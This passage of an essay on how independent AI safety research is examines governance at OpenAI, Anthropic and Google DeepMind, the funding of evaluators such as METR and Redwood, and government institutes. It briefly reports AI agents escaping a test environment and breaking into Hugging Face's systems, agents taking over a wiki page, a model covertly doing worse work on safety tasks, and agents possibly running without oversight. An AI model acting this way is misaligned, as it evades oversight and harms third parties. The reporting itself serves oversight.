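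Mexico's university had even more autonomy on paper, but it had no debt to collect. The government only had to wait until the money ran out, which took about two years. Nobody in the government had the power to remove Ocaranza, but he resigned anyway, and the university then chose someone the president liked better. A lack of money had led to a change of leadership that the law of 1933 was supposed to leave to the university alone.

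An AI safety institute could probably survive without its funding for less time than either. It might have thirty researchers, most of whom could get a better-paid job at a developer within weeks, and no students to protest on its behalf. If a ministry withheld its grant for a year, all the researchers could have left by the time the institute won its case. An endowment would help only if it were large enough to cover the institute's running costs. A promise of annual funding would need a fixed formula and a way for the institute to collect the money without waiting for the government to send it.

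## Safety research inside the developers

Researchers who moved from an unpaid public institute to a developer would gain money, chips and the newest models, but one employer would then control nearly every way of directing their work. An executive at an AI company can move a researcher to another team, choose the projects, allocate compute, decide who sees a model's training records and hold a paper for review. Researchers who know this may change their plans without being asked.

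Companies do all of these things for ordinary reasons. A manager who moves three people from a study of deception to a product fault may just need the fault fixed. But executives can use the same powers just as effectively against an unwelcome finding, and then the researchers' protection depends on whether anyone can overrule those executives.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It has had two parts since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission as well as returns for shareholders. The foundation held 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring, but special shares let it appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time.

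California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for promises listed in the state's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important promises concern the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to take precautions and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must decide safety and security issues based only on the mission, without considering shareholders' financial interests.

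These safeguards have different legal foundations:

| Safeguard | Rests on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Company charter, through special shares | The foundation, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Company charter | The company's board and shareholders, in some cases with the foundation's approval |
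| The committee approves company actions that affect safety | Contract between the foundation and the company | Those two parties, who must promptly send California any material amendment |
| The committee can halt a release | Authority granted by the foundation's board | The foundation's board, after advance notice to California |
| OpenAI keeps these promises | Undertaking to the attorney general | OpenAI and the attorney general, both in writing |

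The undertaking is stronger than a company policy because OpenAI cannot cancel it alone and a California court can hear disputes about it. Under the memorandum, however, the attorney general mostly gets notice of changes and cannot veto them. A later attorney general could also agree to end the arrangement without a vote in any legislature. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has similar conditions, including advance notice of significant changes in governance (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

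The contract is also weak because nearly the same people control both sides of it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, found that every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the foundation. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee.

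Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked for two model delays and met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models. But its members are part-time directors, and the audit found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

These arrangements offer little direct help to a researcher whose project is blocked. No clause in the memorandum protects a safety researcher's post, budget or right to publish. The foundation chooses the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and executives below that level decide what the researchers may do. A committee that can stop a model from going on sale still has no power to make the company give anyone the chips to study it.

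The foundation does have one right that could help researchers. The company must give it, free of charge, the staff, models and research access that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so the foundation could probably afford its own safety laboratory, with better access than any outsider has. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation makes grants and leaves research to the company.

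### Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's owner

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave the power to choose directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own none of the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust holds a special class of shares that at first elected one of the company's five directors and would in time elect three, and it can remove the directors it selects. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board, which now has seven members, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined it.

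This protection rests on the company's charter and the agreement that set up the Trust, and there is no undertaking to a state official like the one in California. When Anthropic created the Trust, it also allowed a sufficiently large majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a failsafe for an experimental design, but it also means that the investors the Trust is supposed to restrain could weaken it if enough of them agreed.

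Anthropic says the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Córdoba's councillors filled vacancies in much the same way before 1918, but they didn't have to consult the people they were supposed to supervise. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes one motive for leniency. But they may still choose successors who resemble them, and the company has a say in the choice. OpenAI's foundation has the same problem, since its directors also choose new directors.

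Google DeepMind has no such body. Google bought DeepMind, then a London laboratory, in 2014, and its leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of shareholder votes.

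Google DeepMind has internal safety councils and a published framework for testing dangerous models, but the company can change both. Its researchers depend on their managers' good sense and on Alphabet's concern for its reputation, which is a weak check on decisions that outsiders never hear about.

OpenAI and Anthropic are better protected at board level, because someone other than the ordinary shareholders can replace the directors. None of the three structures gives a safety team the independence that an Argentine university faculty has from a government minister.

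### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team no longer existed by May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to that share.

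The promise was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year for four years, or 20 units in total, at 5 a year. One of Kahn's sources thought it could have meant one or two units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months.

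In practice the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published a study in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had to give up more ambitious ideas. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

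The cause is less clear. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted as a board member in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this, and some thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another said the shortage dated from the start, in which case Superalignment may simply have lost out to products in the competition for scarce hardware.

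Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to improve to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This is a reasonable view, and many safety researchers share it. But the executives who held it also controlled the company's chips, so they could settle the disagreement without persuading the team.

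Argentina's universities could sue for their missing money because Congress had put a funding formula in a law. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only one sentence in a company announcement and no agreed way to measure what it was owed, and its dispute was with its own employer.

### Merging and moving teams

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI (AI as capable as people at most tasks) had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Early in 2026, the company disbanded its mission alignment team, which was supposed to promote the company's stated purpose, and reassigned the team's seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

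In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left by mid-August. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had left by then too.

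The most serious report came in August, when the *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. Caputo wanted to protect this kind of team from removal. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report and said that experienced leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which different people are now responsible for different risks. The accounts differ over whether this still counts as a team, but nobody appears to have lost a job.

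A merger can help safety research because someone who works beside the people training a model may hear about a problem the day it appears and get a fix into the next run. Altman and Brockman asked in 2024 for a "very tight feedback loop" of this kind.

Putting one executive in charge of both safety and research makes conflicts between the two harder for outsiders to see. When separate executives run them, a disagreement over a launch has to go to someone above them both, which leaves at least some emails. A single executive can settle it alone. Glaese may settle such conflicts well, but a safety researcher who loses the argument has fewer people to appeal to.

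These changes are weaker evidence that management steered safety research than the compute refusals are. Companies often reorganise, and one source told Axios that the wider departures that summer were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. No public evidence shows that OpenAI moved a safety team because of something the team had found. But even a reorganisation made for ordinary reasons could change what those teams worked on, and nobody outside OpenAI's management had to approve it.

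### Papers that companies held back

The best-known case of a company interfering with a paper happened at Google. In 2020 the company added a review for sensitive topics, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis. In December of that year, Reuters reported that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

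That same month Google lost Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Managers had told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the names of Google employees off it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

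A reviewer at any journal could have made Dean's complaint about missing references, and a company may fairly ask for time to read a paper that carries its name. The instruction about tone is harder to defend, because a paper's tone has no bearing on whether its findings are true. The paper on language models came out anyway in March 2021 and became one of the most cited in its field. Google's attempt to stop it probably added to its fame, so it is a poor guide to what happens to papers whose authors quietly agree to withdraw them.

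At OpenAI the disputes have often been about criticism of the company or of AI's effects. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman, the chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was then a member of the board, which had the power to dismiss him. A junior researcher has no such power, and can easily guess that a similar paper would be badly received.

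Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October 2024 partly to publish more freely. He thought a company could reasonably limit what its staff published and had helped write OpenAI's limits, but said they had become too much for him. OpenAI moved his staff to other teams and made its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, responsible for economic research.

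In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two researchers had left over this. One, Tom Cunningham, warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should publish on hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was itself changing the world it studied. The company said it had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

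If *Wired*'s sources are right, the company directed the research, even if every published figure was correct. Kwon's answer does not really address the complaint, because a company can build solutions and still publish the bad news.

Until 2024 OpenAI could also influence people who had already left. Departing employees stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, was embarrassed by it and would have it fixed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Even if it was never enforced, the clause led some of Kahn's sources to speak anonymously for fear of losing their shares.

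### Findings that embarrass the company

Developers also publish things that make them look bad. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* admitted that the company did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. In November, OpenAI published a paper reporting that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks.

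The August admission followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and suspended its largest planned run. It later published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. On 30 July Anthropic published an account of three incidents during its own cybersecurity tests.

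This is good evidence that safety staff can report serious failures, but not all of it is equally strong. Hugging Face had announced the break-in and told the police before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI. The November paper is more impressive because it concerned the model's work on OpenAI's own research tasks. Outsiders had little chance of examining that work, so OpenAI could probably have kept the result to itself.

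In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI had published a long account of another failure that same summer. It may have considered the wiki takeover too minor to announce, but it made that judgement alone.

Published papers cannot show how often a company withholds unflattering studies. Suppose a developer finishes twenty safety studies in a year, and ten of them make it look bad. It publishes three of those and all ten of the others. Outsiders see thirteen papers, three of them unflattering, and may well think the company is honest. They would see the same thing if the company had done only those thirteen studies and published them all. To tell the two cases apart, they would need a list of every study the company had started.

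Even that list would leave out the work that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal, and Superalignment's larger experiments, which needed more chips than the team could get. A single paper, whether it was blocked or published despite embarrassing the company, doesn't show how many others the company has blocked. Disputes that reach the newspapers are probably an unusual sample, since they tend to involve senior people who were willing to quit.

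### Whether to work there

The best argument for doing safety research inside a developer is that the researchers can act on what they find. Within about a month of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training runs and tests that use tools, for models above a certain capability. An outside laboratory could only have recommended this change. Company researchers can also study a model before its release, while there is still time to change it, and use training records that outsiders rarely see.

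Having safety researchers inside developers also has less direct benefits. Engineers who have lunch with someone worried about deception may take it more seriously than if they only read about it. Someone has to be inside a company to notice when it breaks its own rules, and whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports it. If everyone worried about safety refused to work at developers, the remaining staff would presumably be less worried, and the models would still get built.

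Critics answer that the company benefits too, because a respected safety team helps it recruit idealistic engineers, some of whom end up making its models more powerful, and helps it tell legislators that it can regulate itself. Some critics go further and call the jobs largely ceremonial, arguing that safety researchers cannot keep up with how fast their colleagues scale the models. Researchers who do honest, useful work may therefore lend credibility to decisions they had no part in and would have opposed.

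OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, and its staff have changed how the company trains them, so the claim that the jobs are ceremonial goes too far. The argument about credit is stronger, and the Superalignment case supports it. OpenAI got good publicity in July 2023, when it announced the team and the 20 per cent pledge. Its reputation suffered for the broken promise, if it was one, only because Leike resigned in public and half a dozen people risked talking to a reporter.

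Resigning is the main power that safety staff have over their employer, and each person can use it only once. When Leike left OpenAI, its two most senior executives replied publicly, but the company still closed the team. Researchers at a developer usually have to leave and lose access to the models before they can speak freely about them, whereas a professor at an Argentine university who falls out with the government can keep the post and continue criticizing the government for years.

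A particular researcher may therefore have good reason to take such a job, especially to work on problems that need unreleased models. The public has less reason to treat that person's presence as proof that the company is safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he joined because he believes OpenAI could still help to do so. He adds that his joining is not an endorsement, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

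## Safety research in nonprofits, government institutes and universities

Most outsiders who check an AI developer's results work for a nonprofit, a government institute or a university, so the developer cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. Other people can still cut their pay, change what they research or close their workplace.

### Who pays the nonprofits

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

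METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Its founder, Barnes, once described an earlier policy that let these employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR tightened the rule itself and could loosen it again in a year when money is short.

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a joint funding programme based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's other donors include the Pew and Packard charities, the UK's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It also does some paid work for the European AI Office. The donor list on its website gives no amounts, so it does not show which donor METR depends on most.

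METR's ban covers companies and their employees but apparently not investors. Some of its donations come on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, made money from Skype and then invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Another donor, Schmidt Sciences, gives away the fortune of Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. These ties are much weaker than a salary from a developer, but some of METR's money already comes from people who gain when AI companies do well.

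Redwood got $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which had just changed its name from Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion in total across many causes. Most of it came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

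Some groups rely on Coefficient for nearly all their funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger donations to the group, which tracks AI progress and tests models on hard mathematics. These donations add up to about $50 million since 2022, about 96 per cent of it from Coefficient.

Epoch also works under contract for developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests some of its reserves in AI and chip shares. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. That question does not cover when Epoch can disclose a partner's support. In January 2025, Epoch admitted that it had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's support for its FrontierMath test until around the time OpenAI announced a new model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for the test had not known about the support. The test may have been sound, but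 its readers would have wanted to know that OpenAI had supported it.

Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, thinks testers should charge for their work, as auditors do. It generally asks for a market rate, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation. Charging a fee is more open than doing an informal favour, and would free testers from relying on philanthropists. But a tester who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. METR avoids this problem by not charging companies, although it accepts large amounts of free model use from them.

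### Money from Anthropic's staff

The nonprofits' donors may soon get much more of their wealth from AI. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8 per cent of the company. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, the seven pledges would be worth about $97 billion, or somewhat less if new investors have diluted the founders' shares. The $97 billion figure is nearly fourteen times what Coefficient has given away to date.

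Much of this money will go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets, and some may never arrive. But even a small part could change who pays for safety research. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

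A donor with Anthropic shares may sincerely want tough reviewers. Many of the company's staff joined because they were worried about AI, and they have more reason than most people to want its models tested properly. The danger is that such donors will pay for evaluations that help a careful developer look careful, and ignore groups that want all developers to stop. Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Elmore's accusation is hard to test, because a funder could have many reasons for turning down a protest group.

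TNW raises the separate problem that money for checking AI companies would rise and fall with their share prices. A developer short of cash may be tempted to rush its safety work, and at the same time its rich employees would have less to give to the people checking it. A nonprofit could protect itself by saving in good years and keeping those savings out of AI shares.

### What METR leaves out

Donors can refuse to renew a grant, but they don't usually approve each report. A nonprofit's board makes the final decisions, and there is little public information about who chooses METR's board. At American charities, sitting directors often elect new ones, and Córdoba's councils chose their members the same way before 1918.

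METR has been more open about the influence of the companies it studies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without the company's knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but not in a way that would be hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact their own confidential information. Any of them could also have pulled out halfway without METR telling anyone.

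METR also says that needing good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but METR says the relationship was part of the reason. This makes its account a rare written record of an evaluator anticipating companies' reactions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers can now allow for the bias.

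### The charge of insularity

A more general complaint, made in detail in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, is that AI safety researchers train, fund and publish one another. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, pays for much of the field, including MATS and ARENA, the programmes that train many new researchers. Graduates can then join a nonprofit with the same donors and post their results on LessWrong, an online forum. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, they must win the trust of its existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough.

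People also move between these organisations. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, then became head of safety at the US government's AI centre, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, and Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in the dispute over its economic research. A close community has the benefit of giving people who quarrel with a developer somewhere to go, as it did for Cunningham.

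When researchers and funders belong to the same small circle, bad ideas can last longer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace models' internal workings, "misguided" and blames the tastes of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. University language researchers complain that newcomers to this work keep rediscovering old methods. Other critics compare studies of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, to the experiments of fifty years ago that tried to teach apes language. Those researchers badly wanted the experiments to work and read too much into the apes' behaviour. Safety researchers who already fear AI could likewise mistake a model's odd answer for evidence of scheming.

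Defenders have a good answer about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and overworked reviewers are handing papers to ChatGPT. The field is small because few people wanted to work on these problems for a decade, so it isn't surprising that its researchers know each other and share donors.

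The wish to publish quickly explains why a researcher might skip the journals, but not why the critics should come from the same circle. An author can post a paper online today and pay a sceptic from outside the field to criticise it next week. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided ordinary venues, and a common answer, which reflected a preference rather than a need for speed, was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

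Researchers can share a funder's beliefs without the funder directing them, but a funder can direct a field more easily when it pays for most of the work and researchers know what it believes. Coefficient has conceded that it holds a concentrated share of the money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It is also Transformer's main funder, so it is at least willing to pay for criticism of itself. This arrangement lasts only as long as Coefficient remains willing, just as the freedom of people under Pettit's indulgent master depends on his goodwill.

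The circle also includes university researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics at universities such as Berkeley. Because it lacks the staff to evaluate applications, the programme has considered only researchers whom established experts nominate. This saves time but makes it hard for researchers without contacts in the field to get funding.

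### Institutes inside ministries

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, so unlike a nonprofit, it has no right to choose its name or subject. According to the website that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), it is a research organisation within the science department. Its staff are civil servants, most of its money comes from the state, and ministers could close it without passing a law.

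The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it. Kyle explained the change in a letter, which the UK Parliament published as *Letter AI Security Institute*. He wrote that the institute would study the most serious risks, especially to national security, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would deal with bias through other schemes.

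People disagreed about how much this mattered. Fortune (2025) reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle also said the work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who saw a turn away from safety. If Hogarth was right, the change affected few projects. But a minister had still told researchers which subjects to avoid, and they had no legal right to refuse.

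The institute also has no legal power over developers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute therefore needs to stay on good terms with the companies as well as with ministers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder.

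Since then the institute has moved closer to the centre of government. Jade Leung, appointed vice-chair in September 2026, will also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This should help the institute's findings reach ministers quickly, but it also makes the institute less of an outside critic. Ministries can also change at short notice. By October the AI minister spoke for both the Cabinet Office and a new department of business, innovation, science and trade, according to the heading of *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

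Developers have also funded the institute's programmes. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the institute created for independent research. A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant, so OpenAI does not pay researchers directly.

The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 inside NIST, the national standards agency, to help carry out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks, but it would also defend American companies against what Lutnick considered unnecessary foreign regulation. It is awkward for one office to look for faults in a company's model and also argue abroad that the company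 needs less regulation. Although NIST exists by statute, the administration could still change the name and purpose of an office inside it.

The change also affected researchers outside the government. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that a new agreement for the institute's partners, who include universities and nonprofits, no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". Researchers could leave the partnership, but those who stayed had to work under the new priorities.

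*Wired* found a clearer case of a missing publication that August. In October 2024 NIST had helped run an exercise in which teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, but it never released the report. People involved said it was one of several AI documents that were held back for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. If so, officials suppressed the report before the new president had taken office or asked them to.

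Berger says the British and American government institutes have also struggled to keep people, and he sees philanthropy as a way to build up experts whom regulators can hire later. That could work well, but the regulators would then have learned the job from Coefficient's grantees.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's other national AI institute, has much more formal independence. Five universities and a research council founded it in 2015. It is a charity with its own trustees, so no minister can dismiss its chief executive or choose its projects. But it depends heavily on public money, and in 2024 the government awarded it £100 million over five years.

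In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, said its leadership should reflect that, and said its long-term funding might be reviewed. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its money. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down, and the institute promised to do more defence work.

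The minister was only one cause of the trouble. The institute was already closing projects in a reorganisation, and more than ninety of its staff had signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders in late 2024. Innes might have left anyway. Kyle also had a fair claim to a say, because taxpayers were funding the institute and might reasonably want more defence research.

But the letter went well beyond setting a priority by linking the subject of the research, the choice of leaders and the future of the grant. The institute had no other funder who could replace the state, so Kyle could influence the choice of leaders without the legal power to appoint anyone. Mexico's government had done the same in 1935, when Ocaranza resigned after failing to get money for the national university.

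A statute like Argentina's would have helped only partly, because the institute's grant would still have come up for review. But if the institute's researchers had elected its head, a minister who wanted new leadership would have had to persuade them, and the head could have refused the minister more publicly.

### Professors and their chips

Universities give individual researchers, at least senior ones, the best protection. In the United States, a university can normally dismiss a tenured professor only for good cause or in a financial emergency. A tenured professor can therefore report that a model is dangerous without losing their job, even if the report angers the university's richest donor. A British law ended tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, but it also protects academics' freedom to question accepted ideas without risking their jobs.

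Tenure does not cover doctoral students or researchers on short contracts, who do most of the experiments. They depend on their professor's grants and may want a job at a developer afterwards. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A developer can therefore hire away much of a research group without trying to influence it.

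Institutional autonomy protects the university but can harm the people in it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors, but its parent faculty, rather than a minister or company, stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020. The institute closed in 2024.

Compute is a bigger obstacle for most academics. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, by Transformer's estimate, along with a large team of expensive engineers. *$100K or 100 Days*, a 2024 paper by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed fifty academics at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 or less out of 5, and only a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip for training. The sample is small and two years old, and AI chips have changed a lot since, but the gap between academics and frontier developers is so large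 that a better survey would very likely still show it.

Academics do not need 100,000 chips to study a finished model, and many useful experiments run on a handful. Krueger says many researchers still feel they must join a company to work on the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics. A professor who stays at a university may choose questions that fit the available chips, even if other questions matter more.

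Universities also take money from the companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known count. It found that more than half of the AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The count doesn't show whether the money changed any results, and it predates ChatGPT. There seems to be no comparable recent count for professors who study AI safety, even though the field is very concerned with conflicts of interest.

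Researchers could apply for public grants instead, but American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. A professor who wants to avoid funding from both the developers and Coefficient may therefore have few options.

### The six channels compared

The table shows who can use each channel of direction in the three kinds of workplace.

| Channel | Nonprofits | Government institutes | Universities |
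|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | The board and managers; little public evidence on who chooses METR's board | Ministers and officials | The university; tenure protects senior staff but not students or people on short contracts |
| Choice of problems | The nonprofit, within what donors will support | Ministers set the remit, as both governments did in 2025 | The professor, within what grants and equipment allow |
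| Money and compute | A few large donors, plus free model use from developers; METR's donor list gives no amounts | The state, plus OpenAI's gift to a British research fund | Public agencies, donors and companies; no recent count of industry funding for safety research |
| Access to models | Developers | Developers; the British institute had no statutory powers as of July 2025 | Developers, except for models with published weights |
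| Publication | METR could publish without company approval in 2026, but with redactions; terms elsewhere are often private | Officials; NIST reportedly held back at least one report | Usually the researcher, unless a sponsor's contract says otherwise; no figures on how often it does |
| Anticipation | METR says its relations with companies affected some decisions | Reported at NIST in 2024; no systematic evidence | Plausible among junior researchers; no direct evidence for AI safety |

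## Compute, model access and revenue: where legal protection fails

A legislature could give an AI safety laboratory an elected council, secure posts and a guaranteed grant, but developers would still decide which of their models it could study. They would have this power even without a seat on the council, because the laboratory could not get the models from anyone else.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik described this kind of power in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which set out resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation has to satisfy whoever supplies the things it cannot work without, so a supplier can influence it without giving orders. A supplier has more power the more important the resource is, the more freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and the harder it is to find elsewhere. A laboratory cannot work without electricity, but an ordinary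 power company has no influence over the research because it has to serve everyone who pays the bill. The company would have a great deal of influence if it could choose its customers and had no competitors.

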